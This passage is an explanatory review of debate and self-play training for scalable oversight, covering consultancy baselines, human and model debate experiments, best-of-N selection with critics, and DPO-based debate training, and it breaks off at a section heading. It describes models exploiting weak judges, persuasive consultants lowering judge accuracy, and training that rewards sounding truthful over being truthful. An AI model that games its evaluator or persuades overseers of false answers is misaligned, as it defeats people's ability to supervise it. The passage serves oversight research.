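# Self-play debate training with model judges, and whether its gains reach questions without an answer key

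## Debate, its judge and the hidden answer

In debate training, a language model argues a question against a copy of itself in front of a judge, and it earns a reward when the judge sides with it. The judge is usually a weaker model but can be a person. The training needs no answer key. Three researchers proposed the method in 2018 for work that people cannot check themselves, and since 2023 several groups have trained language models this way.

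Most training of AI assistants uses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which annotators compare or score a model's outputs and training makes the highly rated kinds more frequent. This works as long as the annotators can tell good work from bad. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) gives examples of work they may not be able to judge, since confirming the solution to a graduate-level physics problem takes expertise and evaluating a literature review takes a lot of time. When annotators cannot tell true from false, they reward whatever sounds true, and *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) argues that RLHF then trains models to sound truthful whether or not they are. Research on scalable oversight looks for supervision methods that keep working as AI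 systems become more capable than their supervisors.

### The 2018 proposal

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) rank tasks by how hard they are for a person to supervise. A person can demonstrate the easiest tasks. Some harder tasks, such as a robot's backflip, are ones a person cannot perform but can judge on sight. At the next level, answers have flaws too subtle for the person to notice, so the person needs a critic to point them out. The critic may also be wrong or dishonest, so another critic has to check the criticism, and so on. They propose having two AI systems debate, with each pointing out the flaws in what the other says.

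In the basic game, two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so one side's gain is the other's loss. In one example, Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge sees only the line of argument that two strong debaters thought would decide the question, not a full list of each place's merits. Similarly, a beginner at the board game Go cannot evaluate a champion's move but can count the score once two champions have finished the game.

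The case for debate training depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, honesty is the winning strategy and training should push debaters towards it. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as empirical and say it may hold in some settings and fail in others. But they also prove a theorem about idealised debates, whose conditions matter later for philosophical questions.

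The 2018 paper proposes debate as a way to train a model rather than a way to settle individual questions. The verdicts from the debates train the model, and after training it can simply state its answer, with no opponent or judge present. The debates therefore matter for how they change the model.

In self-play, the model debates a copy of itself, a method that had already produced very strong Go and chess programs. The copy is always about as strong as the model, so the game gets harder as the model improves. The judge, however, stays fixed. Irving and colleagues warned against training the judge and debaters together in a test of debate, because teaching the judge during the game requires already knowing the truth, and debate is meant to work without that knowledge.

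### One debate, from question to reward

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model on competition-style mathematics. To illustrate their procedure, suppose the model is asked how many positive whole numbers below 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5.

One model plays both parts under different instructions. As Alice, the proposer, it reasons in private and then writes a solution that adds the 33 multiples of 3 to the 19 multiples of 5 and subtracts the 6 numbers that appear in both lists, giving 46. As Bob, the critic, it reads the question and the written solution, but not Alice's private reasoning, and writes a short critique. Suppose Bob wrongly objects that Alice forgot to count 100, when the question asks for numbers below 100. The judge then reads the question, the solution and the critique, and decides that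 Alice wins if it judges her final answer correct. A language model's output varies from run to run, so the experimenters run the judge eight times and average the votes. If six votes go to Alice, her reward is 6/8, or 0.75, and Bob's is 1 minus that, or 0.25.

The training program then has the model write several critiques of the same solution, or several solutions to the same question. It collects the judge's votes on each and adjusts the model to make the better-rewarded ones more likely. If another of Bob's critiques had won four votes out of eight, training would favour it over the complaint about 100, without checking which of the two was fairer. The program trains the same model in both roles and does not train the judge.

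None of this uses the correct answer, 46. The experimenters have an answer key, but they use it separately to check how well the model and the judge are doing. Other groups vary the details. Arnesen and colleagues, for instance, set a debater's reward equal to the confidence they expect the judge to have in its side at the end of the debate, so a debater earns 0.8 if they expect the judge to be 80% sure.

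### Consultancy: the same judge without the opponent

To find out what the opponent contributes to a debate, Michael and colleagues (2023) removed the opponent in a comparison condition called consultancy. A single expert, the consultant, argues to the judge for one of two possible answers. A coin toss decides which answer, so the consultant defends the wrong one half the time. The judge may ask questions before deciding. The experimenters doubled the consultant's length limits so that a round of consultancy contained as much argument as a round of debate.

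Consultancy is the natural comparison because it resembles what people already do. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one chatbot's answer is in the position of a consultancy judge. RLHF is similar in that a non-expert judges one expert they cannot fully trust. Michael and colleagues intended consultancy to represent the worst case of RLHF, deliberately including the dishonesty that training might introduce.

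Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, acknowledge that consultancy is a weak baseline in their comparison because the consultant must argue for the wrong answer half the time. They therefore add a condition in which the judge answers alone. This is the more demanding test, since debate can beat consultancy and still leave the judge no more accurate than it would be without debate. They also study open consultancy, where the consultant argues for the answer it selects as correct.

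### Who chooses the answer

The same choice arises in debate. In many experiments, the researchers assign one debater the correct answer and the other a wrong one. This makes the judge's accuracy easier to interpret, because a judge who guesses will be right half the time. But it departs from the original game, in which both debaters choose what to argue for and may agree. Irving and colleagues saw it as an advantage of their proposal that no debater is forced to lie. A debater with an assigned side also has no answer of its own for training to improve, so researchers can only measure whether training the debaters leads the judge to decide better.

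When the proposer picks its own answer, researchers can also test whether its answers improve, which is arguably more useful to know because the trained model will eventually answer without a debate. The proposer picks its own answer in the mathematics training described above and in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), where the critic may agree with the proposer or oppose it. The DeepMind critic has more incentive to oppose, because its reward is whatever Alice fails to win, so it gains when she loses even if she is right.

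### What the judge lacks

An experiment on supervision needs a judge who is at a disadvantage to the debaters, but it also needs someone who knows the right answer to score the result. The usual solution, called sandwiching, places the AI system between a non-expert who supervises it and an expert or answer key used to check how well the supervision worked. Experimenters have two main ways to make the judge a non-expert.

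One is an information gap, where the debaters can read something that the judge cannot. In 2018, Irving and colleagues let the debaters see a handwritten digit, while the judge saw only the few pixels they revealed. They described this as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more".

The standard material for language models is *QuALITY*, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, most of them science-fiction stories. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) hired 22 writers, most with a background in literature or teaching, to read texts averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and write questions with four options each. Some annotators then answered with 45 seconds per question, enough to skim or search for a phrase, while others read the whole text without hurrying. Questions that most of the hurried readers got wrong form the hard half, 3,360 of 6,737. The correct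 option is the one a majority of annotators chose. Pang and colleagues discarded questions that had no majority answer or that most careful readers found ambiguous or unanswerable, so the answer key records agreement among readers and leaves out contested questions.

Debate researchers take hard multiple-choice questions about a story and keep two of the four options, the correct one and the wrong one that annotators found most tempting. The debaters read the story. The judge sees only their arguments and the short passages they quote, which software checks word for word against the text. Because the story is fiction, the judge can't rely on general knowledge. In one transcript from Arnesen and colleagues, the question is why a family is travelling together. One debater says they are missionaries who want to colonise new planets, and quotes a character's hope of raising a large community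 there. The other says they are out to make money, and quotes a grandfather grumbling about his hundred million dollars. Each accuses the other of misreading the quotation.

The other way is a capability gap, in which everyone sees the same material but the judge is the weaker reasoner. This is closer to the situation that worries people. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues argue that future systems will probably exceed humans in mathematics, logic and many other areas, not only in access to documents, so experiments with hidden stories can show only part of what debate might do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites the same limitation. A capability gap is harder to arrange than an information gap, which researchers can create by hiding a story. A weaker model may be nearly as good as the debaters at a given task, and researchers have to test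 the judge alone on that task to find out. In Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, Irving asked, "What is the dimension along which the debaters know more?"

### Three measures that can part ways

Reports of success in this field can refer to different quantities. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) defines the *win rate* as the share of questions on which the judge picks a given debater's answer, which can be computed without an answer key. *Judge accuracy* is the share of questions on which the judge's verdict matches the key. *Proposer accuracy* is the share on which the proposer's own answer matches the key, regardless of the judge's verdict, and it applies only when the model chooses which answer to defend.

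When the sides are balanced, a debater playing against a copy of itself wins half the time, however good it becomes. Arnesen and colleagues therefore measure win rates in a tournament between versions of the model from different stages of training.

Training a consultant to win more often can make its judge less accurate. Suppose a consultant defends the correct answer on 50 questions and the wrong one on another 50. Before training, the judge accepts 40 of the correct answers and 20 of the wrong ones. The consultant wins 60% of the time, and the judge is right 70% of the time, because it accepts 40 correct answers and rejects 30 wrong ones. After training, the judge accepts 48 of the correct answers and 42 of the wrong ones, so the consultant's win rate rises to 90% while the judge's accuracy falls to 56%. If the consultant won every time, the judge's accuracy would be exactly 50%, the same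 as random guessing.

Suppose a proposer faces a critic on 100 problems. Before training, the proposer solves 60, and the judge accepts 50 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones. After training, the proposer solves 75, but the critic has become so persuasive that the judge accepts only 40 of the right answers and none of the wrong ones.

| Invented example | Win rate | Judge accuracy | Proposer accuracy |
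|---|---|---|---|
| Consultant, before training | 60% | 70% | does not apply |
| Consultant, after training | 90% | 56% | does not apply |
| Proposer with critic, before training | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| Proposer with critic, after training | 40% | 65% | 75% |

During the same training run, the proposer got better at mathematics but won fewer debates, and the judge became less reliable. Someone who saw only the win rate would conclude that training had harmed the proposer and, in the consultant's case, that it had gone very well. The answer key is needed to see that both conclusions are wrong.

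The mathematics problems and QuALITY questions have answer keys, but the experimenters keep them out of the training. Sandra Wachter, who studies ethics and law at the Oxford Internet Institute, objected in Quanta Magazine that the early tests all had clearly right or wrong answers, while many real questions are less clear-cut. Julian Michael, who had helped to run several of those tests, doubted in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate* (2024), that success at debate would settle questions about values. The DeepMind team that trained the mathematics model regards transfer to domains without verifiable answers as the most critical open question. Philosophy is an extreme example of such a domain, because even the experts don't have the answers.

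## Results from debate without training

Before training models to win debates, researchers wanted to know whether reading a debate helps a judge. Their first debaters were people. Later they used language models, which they made more persuasive by switching to a better model or by sampling several arguments and keeping the best. Neither method changes a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so both take much less compute than a training run.

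### Human debaters

The first tests found no benefit. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to argue for assigned answers to QuALITY questions. Each argument was at most 500 characters long and came with one to three short quotations from the story. Writers earned a bonus each time a judge picked their answer, and the bonus was five times larger if that answer was wrong. The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds per question and could skim the story.

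The workers rotated through three versions of the task. About half the questions had a wrong option that had tempted both hurried and careful readers. On these, the workers were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% when they also saw both sides' quotations, and 71.7% when they saw the quotations and the arguments. In a survey afterwards, nearly a quarter of the workers said they had come to mistrust the arguments and ignore them.

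These writers never saw each other's arguments, so nobody pointed out the other side's mistakes. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments and gave 16 of the better judges five minutes per decision. The judges were right 72.2% of the time after reading the arguments and counter-arguments, and 74.8% of the time when they had only the story and the quotations. The difference was not statistically significant. Paying judges to abstain when unsure did not reveal a benefit either.

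A year later, Michael and colleagues got a positive result with questions from the same dataset. Their 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.04). Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies.

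Michael and colleagues point to several design differences that could explain the change. Their judges never saw the story, whereas the earlier judges could skim it and may have learned more that way than from the arguments. Their judges could also ask questions and chose when to stop, so a debater always had to consider that the opponent might get another round to expose a false claim. In the earlier experiments, writers never had to defend an argument against criticism.

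The comparison also changed, which may matter as much. Parrish and colleagues compared debate with reading the story and both sides' quotations. Michael and colleagues compared it with consultancy, and no judge in their study saw the quotations without the arguments. Their 84% accuracy with debate shows that an opponent helps a judge who depends on an untrustworthy expert. They did not test whether the arguments added anything to the quotations, so the two sets of results do not contradict each other.

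The judges look worse when their confidence is scored as well as their accuracy. Michael and colleagues scored each judge by the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. This penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Giving the wrong answer a 95% chance scores about −4.3, whereas answering "50%" at the outset scores −1. The average score was −0.89 in human debates and −1.24 in human consultancies. Consultancy judges were right about three-quarters of the time, but on average they would have scored better by answering "50%" at the outset.

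When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate lost its advantage over consultancy. Judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 rarely engaged with its opponent, and about a third of the text it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. It was also bad at arguing for wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it defended the right one. Human consultants who defended the wrong answer fooled their judges 40% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-4.

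Michael and colleagues concluded that debate should become more useful as debaters improve, and consultancy more dangerous. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had not used the evidence well, and a stronger debater might have. But a stronger dishonest debater would also do better, and the differences between the human and GPT-4 conditions were not statistically significant. Testing the prediction required debaters whose skill the experimenters could vary.

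### More persuasive models

In 2024, Khan and colleagues had language models argue for three rounds about QuALITY stories that the judge could not read.

To strengthen a debater, Khan and colleagues used best-of-N selection. The model writes N versions of its next argument, and a second model, prompted to stand in for the judge and equally unable to see the story, keeps the version it finds most persuasive. Nothing in this procedure uses the answer key. With GPT-4-Turbo as the debater and N = 16, judges reached these accuracies:

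| Judge | Question only | Consultancy | Debate | Full story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | not tested |

The model judge did no better than guessing when given only the question. Debate closed about 60% of the gap between that score and the score of a judge given the story. Khan and colleagues also used 21 human judges, selected partly for agreeing with one another. These judges came close to the 89% accuracy that earlier annotators had reached on hard questions with access to the text. Letting the human judges question the debaters did not change the judges' accuracy.

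The more important result for training is that the judge was more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. Khan and colleagues built 20 debaters from four language models, using different values of N and a method in which the model revises its argument after criticism. They measured persuasiveness in a tournament, giving each debater an Elo rating, the kind used in chess, where a lead of 100 points predicts winning 64% of the time. Debaters were more persuasive when they defended the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for higher-rated debaters. Khan and colleagues then measured the judge's accuracy on new questions, with each debater facing a copy of itself.

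As consultants became more persuasive, by contrast, the judge became less accurate. Khan and colleagues suggest that models already defended correct answers well after ordinary RLHF, so selection had more room to improve their defence of wrong ones.

Some of this contrast may come from the judge. Michael pointed out in his talk that the model judge in this experiment believed the lone consultant about 90% of the time. Because half of the consultants' answers were wrong, it could be right at most 60% of the time. Human judges were harder to fool, and with them debate led consultancy by 10 points instead of 22. According to Michael, Arnesen and colleagues therefore trained a better-calibrated judge for their later self-play experiment.

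In preliminary experiments, the NYU Alignment Research Group varied debaters' skill by several means, including best-of-N selection and some training, and found that a fixed judge became more accurate as debaters improved. The same effect appeared in comparison conditions without debate's distinctive features, so a rise in accuracy with more skilful debaters is weak evidence that the contest between them caused it.

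Khan and colleagues also tested quotations and arguments separately. The judge did best when debaters could only quote the story and worst when they could only argue. Letting debaters add any text of their own gave the wrong side more chances to mislead. This fits what Parrish and colleagues found with people, and it suggests that much of the gain came from the judge seeing parts of the hidden story. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified evidence, a dishonest debater could invent a different story, and a judge who had not read the real one could not tell.

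### When the judge sees everything

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested whether the benefit would remain when no text was hidden from the judge. They used 128 questions from each of nine tasks. Three tasks hid an article from the judge, five gave everyone the same written questions on subjects such as mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, and one used questions with images. The debaters were Gemini Pro 1.5, and the judges were four models of different strengths.

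Debate beat consultancy on all the tasks. It clearly beat a judge answering alone only on tasks where the article was hidden from the judge, and only for judges stronger than Gemma 7B, the weakest model. On those tasks, judges did better still when they could read the article themselves.

On the written questions with nothing hidden, the result depended on the judge:

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone |
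|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | less accurate |
| GPT-3.5 | more accurate (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | no significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | less accurate |

Kenton and colleagues set aside two of these judges. They think Gemma 7B was too weak to follow the debates, while Gemini Pro 1.5 was the same model as the debaters, so there was no gap between judge and debaters. Only one of the other two judges gained, and a p-value of 0.037 is weak evidence with this many comparisons. The question with images showed no significant difference either.

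Selecting the most persuasive of several arguments helped less than in the earlier experiment. When a debater wrote four versions of each argument and picked the most persuasive itself, its Elo rating rose, but the judge's accuracy did not change significantly. Stronger debater models made the judge only slightly more accurate, and on tasks without a hidden article there was little difference between debaters. Kenton and colleagues called the selection result a mildly negative sign for training, because selection is meant to stand in for it.

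The results were more encouraging when one model chose which answer to defend. On the tasks with a hidden article, it chose correctly 88% of the time. When the model argued alone, as a consultant, it convinced the judge about equally often whether its choice was right or wrong. When it faced an opponent, the judge rejected far more of the wrong choices but also more of the right ones. Overall, judges on these tasks were more accurate with the consultant.

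A judge's overall accuracy can be a misleading measure of its usefulness for training. If a consultant is right 88% of the time, a judge that always agrees with it is 88% accurate, but it rewards right and wrong answers equally, so training does not favour the right ones. A less accurate judge can provide a better reward if it gives wrong answers noticeably less reward than right ones.

### Selecting solutions and critiques together

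Both 2024 studies used models much weaker than today's and measured whether the judge decided well. In 2026, Arcadia Alignment, a group working on scalable oversight, used current models and measured the proposer's accuracy instead. It also let the proposer write its own solution, whereas the earlier studies offered two options.

The group's method, nested best-of-N selection, imitates a contest between a proposer and a critic without training either. For each question, a model writes N solutions, then M critiques of each one. The judge reads every pair of solution and critique and assesses whether the solution is correct. Each pair's score is the probability the judge gives to "yes", divided by the total probability it gives to "yes" and "no".

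To get the judge to reject a solution, the critic draws m critiques at random and keeps the one that gives the solution the lowest score. Averaging this lowest score over all possible draws gives the solution's value, which is its expected score against a critic that draws m critiques. The proposer draws n solutions and keeps the one with the highest value. The answer key is used only afterwards, to check how often the selected solution is correct.

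The chances of each choice follow from a formula, so the experimenters need not repeat the draws. If the N solutions are ranked from worst (1) to best (N), and the same one can come up more than once, the proposer keeps the solution ranked r with probability

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

The first term is the chance that none of the n draws ranks above r, and the second subtracts the chance that all of them rank below r. The same formula applies to the critic, with the ranking reversed. Larger values of n and m mean stronger selection.

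Take an invented tree with two solutions and two critiques of each. Solution A is wrong but looks convincing, and solution B is right.

| Solution | Score after first critique | Score after second critique | Value with a random critique | Value with a best-of-2 critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong) | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.525 |
| B (right) | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.575 |

A critic that picks a critique at random exposes A's mistake half the time, so A has a higher value than B. A critic that draws two critiques finds the lower-scoring one with probability 3/4. This lowers A's value to 0.75 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.90 = 0.525, below B's. A proposer that draws two solutions keeps the higher-valued one with probability 3/4, so its accuracy is 25% against the random critic and 75% against the selective one.

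A stronger critic can also do harm. Suppose the second critique of B is false but persuasive, and lowers B's score to 0.30. The selective critic will usually pick that critique, so B's value falls to about 0.39 and the proposer prefers A again. Selecting critiques helps only if the ones that most persuade the judge tend to point out real mistakes.

### The 28 questions

Arcadia Alignment used 50 solutions per question, 50 critiques per solution and, in a longer version of the debate, 20 rebuttals of each critique by the proposer. That comes to about 52,500 model calls and roughly $500 per question, so the main experiment covered only 28 questions. They came from LiveCodeBench (programming problems), miniF2F (theorems to prove in Lean, a language in which software can check proofs) and ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles on grids). The debaters were Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the main judge was Qwen3.6-35B,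 a weaker model. The group picked questions that Sonnet solved in at most 60% of its attempts, to leave room for improvement.

With no critic, selecting the solutions that the judge rated highest raised accuracy by about 20 points on the grid puzzles. On the programming problems, this selection raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy, so the judge was rewarding convincing mistakes. Adding a critic made the proposer win less often but answer correctly more often on both the programming problems and the Lean proofs.

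Rebuttals raised accuracy further on the programming problems and grid puzzles but lowered it on the Lean proofs. To check whether debate helped only by using more computation, the group let the proposer think for as long as the longest debate, with no critic. Debate did better than this extra thinking on the programming problems and puzzles but worse on the Lean proofs.

Making the critic stronger barely changed proposer accuracy, which was about the same with an ordinary critique as with the most damaging of ten. Selecting the best rebuttals did not reliably help either. The pattern held for other debaters and judges, and for 30 questions that Arcadia Alignment drew more randomly. The group does not conclude that optimising the critic is useless, because stronger selection uses fewer samples, so its estimates are noisier and could hide a small gain.

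The "ordinary" critic was also a stronger baseline than it sounds, because a solution's value against it is the average score over the whole pool of critiques, which is steadier than the judge's reaction to any one of them. In a follow-up analysis, the group found that averaging the judge's scores over extra critiques helped a great deal, but picking out the most damaging critique added little, except on the programming problems with rebuttals.

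A stronger critic can help when it finds an input on which a program fails. On five of the ten programming problems, selection improved accuracy by favouring critics that had found such an input. On another problem, even the best critics could not find one, and selection made accuracy worse.

In one of the successes, the judge reached the right verdict by relying on a wrong calculation. The problem asks how many random steps it takes, on average, to visit every point of a branching network, and the proposer had guessed a formula from a single example. In an ordinary critique, the critic tried several small cases, decided that the formula fitted all of them and still called it wrong. The judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. In the strongest critique, the critic showed that the formula gives 6 for a centre with two neighbours and said the true answer was 4, and the judge lowered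 the chance to zero. The formula does fail there, but the true answer is 5, because the first step reaches one neighbour and getting from there to the other takes four more steps on average.

### Why selection may not predict training

Selecting the best of N responses only chooses among things the model already writes, one question at a time, while training changes what the model writes and carries habits from one question to the next. If some phrase or style sways the judge on every topic, training can teach the model to use it everywhere, and Arcadia Alignment says its method cannot detect such tricks. Training can also optimize for persuasion much further than selection, which stopped making GPT-4-Turbo debaters more persuasive beyond N = 16 in the experiments of Khan and colleagues.

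Arcadia Alignment replies that its selection is strong enough to be informative. Selection moved win rates by more than 20 points and was already exploiting the judge on the programming problems. The group also cites earlier work in which selection and reinforcement learning followed similar curves of accuracy against reward, though reinforcement learning went further along them. But it concedes that the comparison is less straightforward with two competing players.

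The players also differed from the ones a training run would use. To save money, the group switched off Sonnet's private reasoning, so critics worked out their objections in front of the judge. They often raised several false flaws before finding a real one, and by then the judge had reason to distrust them. The judge answered with a single word. Letting it reason first on the programming problems changed little, except that it judged better when there was no critic.

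Because of these differences, selection could underestimate the results of training as well as overestimate them. Arcadia Alignment describes success under selection as necessary but not sufficient for success in training. It may not be necessary, because a trained critic may learn to find errors that the untrained critic misses in every sample. Kenton and colleagues similarly noted that, although extra rounds did not help in their experiments, models trained to debate might learn to use those rounds to answer their opponents. The 2026 training runs with a proposer and a critic test the effect of training directly, by updating the model and then measuring its answers.

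## Self-play training on stories the judge cannot read

The first attempt to train language models through debate made them better debaters but did not clearly help the judge. Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, trained Anthropic's model Claude 2 to argue about QuALITY stories that the judge could not read. In Anthropic's earlier attempts, models had failed to engage with their opponents over several rounds, so each side gave a single speech without seeing the other's. A second model judged the two speeches, and the reward for each speech depended on how strongly the judge preferred its answer.

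Training made the debaters more persuasive, and the judge's accuracy on 500 held-out questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. But Radhakrishnan also trained the judge, using the correct answers to other questions. A judge trained on those questions without any arguments stayed at about 67%, so the main judge had evidently learned to make better use of the arguments. With the same judge, stronger debaters did not lead to noticeably higher accuracy than weaker ones. Radhakrishnan suspected that the models of the time were too weak for the effect to appear, and proposed next training a judge on questions with known answers, freezing it, and then training debaters on a new task to see whether the judge became more accurate.

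A year later, Arnesen and colleagues at New York University reported the first case in which training language models to win debates made a judge more accurate. They trained the judge before the debaters and then kept it fixed, so any change in its accuracy had to come from the debates. Their debater was a small open model with 8 billion parameters, which suggests that the limits of Claude 2 do not fully explain the earlier result.

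### Preparing the judge

Each debate has two turns. Each debater first writes an opening speech without seeing the other's. Both then read the two openings and write a second speech each. The judge reads all four speeches, picks a winner and gives its confidence, from 50% to 100%.

A debater's reward is the judge's confidence in its side, so the judge has to be well calibrated, meaning that answers it gives a 70% chance should be right about 70% of the time. Arnesen and colleagues chose GPT-4-Turbo as their judge, but it was overconfident. It also sided with consultants 72% of the time before they had been trained to persuade it, although half were defending the wrong answer.

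To correct both faults, Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned the judge (trained it further) on 851 debates and 760 consultancies from earlier experiments by Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues. It learned to predict the human judges' verdicts and confidence. Those judges were wrong about 10% of the time, so some of the verdicts it learned from were mistaken. The team's interim report, *NYU Debate Training Update* (samarnesen, 2024), explains that a judge trained on the correct answers instead was less well calibrated, probably because an answer key contains no degrees of confidence.

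The interim report measured the improvement on debates with one speech per side. Accuracy rose from 69% to 74%. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome (1 or 0), fell from 0.29 to 0.17, and lower is better. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4-Turbo scored worse than a judge that always answered "50%", which would score 0.25.

The fine-tuned judge still writes a debater's name and a percentage, but the experimenters ignore the percentage. They use the probability that the judge assigns to writing each debater's name, which was better calibrated than the percentage.

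In this experiment, the judge is a more capable model than the debaters, and its only disadvantage is that it cannot read the story. The group did not use a weaker judge because, according to the interim report, models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B did little or no better than guessing in informal tests. The group suspected that these models had trouble reasoning over transcripts of about a thousand tokens, whoever wrote them.

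### Teaching a small model to debate

The debater started as a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, that another company had modified to process much longer texts. The original could process about 8,000 tokens, and some QuALITY stories are longer than 10,000.

An untrained model of this kind debates badly. One test question asks whether a man in a science-fiction story wanted to ask his girlfriend to marry him forever or to live with him for a while. Both untrained debaters greet the ladies and gentlemen and the judge, then argue without quoting the story. samarnesen reports that other open models also sounded like school debaters and often ran out of space before reaching their main argument.

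Arnesen and colleagues therefore first trained the model to imitate better debaters. They used 564 speeches from 97 human debates and 2,010 GPT-4-Turbo speeches from 335 debates, with each GPT-4-Turbo speech chosen as the best of 32 attempts. They also mixed in 1,716 instruction-following examples to preserve the model's ability to follow prompts. After this supervised fine-tuning, the model quotes the hero's rehearsed line "Will you be provisionally mine?" to show that he wants a temporary arrangement. It also repeats itself until it reaches the length limit.

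Supervised fine-tuning only teaches a model to write like its examples. For self-play, the model needs to learn which of its own speeches the judge finds more convincing.

### Branching one debate into four

To compare two speeches fairly, the experimenters need both to answer the same question, defend the same side and respond to the same opponent. They get such pairs by branching the debate, a procedure they call branching rollouts.

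They choose one of the two debaters as the target. In the first turn, the target writes two openings and its opponent writes one. This produces two versions of the debate, which differ only in the target's opening. In each version, the target then writes two second speeches and the opponent writes one. The result is four complete debates, and the judge reads each separately.

Suppose the judge gives these confidences in the target's answer:

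| Target's opening | Target's second speech | Judge's final confidence in the target |
|---|---|---|
| Opening 1 | Reply 1a | 0.90 |
| Opening 1 | Reply 1b | 0.70 |
| Opening 2 | Reply 2a | 0.65 |
| Opening 2 | Reply 2b | 0.55 |

Each reply appears in only one debate, so its reward is the confidence from that debate. Each opening appears in two debates, so its reward is the average of their confidences, which is 0.80 for opening 1 and 0.60 for opening 2. The four debates give three training pairs: the two openings, the two replies to opening 1, and the two replies to opening 2. Replies 1a and 2a do not form a pair because they follow different openings.

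These rewards do not depend on whether the target is defending the correct answer, so training also makes it better at defending wrong answers. The judge's accuracy can improve only if training helps the correct side more than the wrong side.

### The loss function

Arnesen and colleagues trained the model on these pairs with a modified form of direct preference optimisation (DPO). In ordinary DPO, a label marks one of two responses as better, and training makes that response more likely relative to the other. They chose DPO over standard reinforcement learning because it is easier to implement and tune. However, a plain label doesn't record how much better the preferred response is, so ordinary DPO treats a speech that wins 0.95 to 0.05 the same as one that wins 0.71 to 0.69.

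The modified version uses the size of the difference. Let x be the prompt, containing the story, the question and any earlier speeches, and let y₁ and y₂ be two speeches written in response to it, with rewards r₁ and r₂. The judge's scores set a target preference for y₁:

P = σ(γr₁ − γr₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The function σ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 0.5. The constant γ controls how strongly a difference in reward affects that probability, and Arnesen and colleagues set it to 7 for debate. The two openings above differ in reward by 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20. Multiplying by 7 gives 1.4, and σ(1.4) is about 0.80, so the model should prefer opening 1 with a probability of about 80%.

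| Rewards of the two speeches | Target preference with γ = 7 | Target in ordinary DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.998 | 1 |
| 0.80 and 0.60 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 0.71 and 0.69 | 0.53 | 1 |

The model's own preference comes from how far training has changed the probability of each speech:

P_θ = σ(β[log(π_θ(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)) − log(π_θ(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x))]).

Here π_θ(y₁|x) is the probability that the model in training would write y₁, and π_ref(y₁|x) is the same probability for the reference model, a frozen copy from before self-play. At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and P_θ is 0.5. Training then adjusts the model to minimise the loss:

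L = H(P, P_θ) − α π_θ(y₊), where H(P, P_θ) = −P log P_θ − (1 − P) log(1 − P_θ).

The first term, the cross-entropy, is smallest when the model's preference equals the target. For the two openings, training raises P_θ from 0.5 towards 0.80, and if P_θ overshoots, this term pushes it back down. Ordinary DPO has a target of 1, which the model can never reach, so training keeps raising the preferred speech's probability relative to the other's.

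The constant β, set to 0.5, determines how far the model has to move from the reference to reach a given P_θ. P_θ reaches 0.80 when the probability of opening 1 relative to opening 2 is about 16 times what it was in the reference model. A larger β would require a smaller change, which limits the risk that the model drifts into odd text that happens to score well.

The second term rewards the model for giving a high probability to y₊, the better of the two speeches. Without it, the model could lower the cross-entropy by making both speeches less likely, as long as the worse one fell further, because the cross-entropy depends only on how their probabilities compare. The weight α is only 0.005. Arnesen and colleagues print a plus sign before this term, but minimising that version would make the better speech less likely, the opposite of their stated purpose.

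They also tried two other rewards based on the judge's confidence. One was its logarithm, and the other was its log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the confidence to one minus the confidence. A rise from 90% to 99% increases the log-odds much more than a rise from 50% to 59%, though both increase plain confidence by the same amount. After one round of training, models trained with either alternative beat one trained with ordinary DPO in about 70% of debates, but lost narrowly to the model trained on plain confidence, winning 42% and 41% of debates against it. Using the size of the judge's preference therefore made more difference than the exact formula.

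### How much self-play there was

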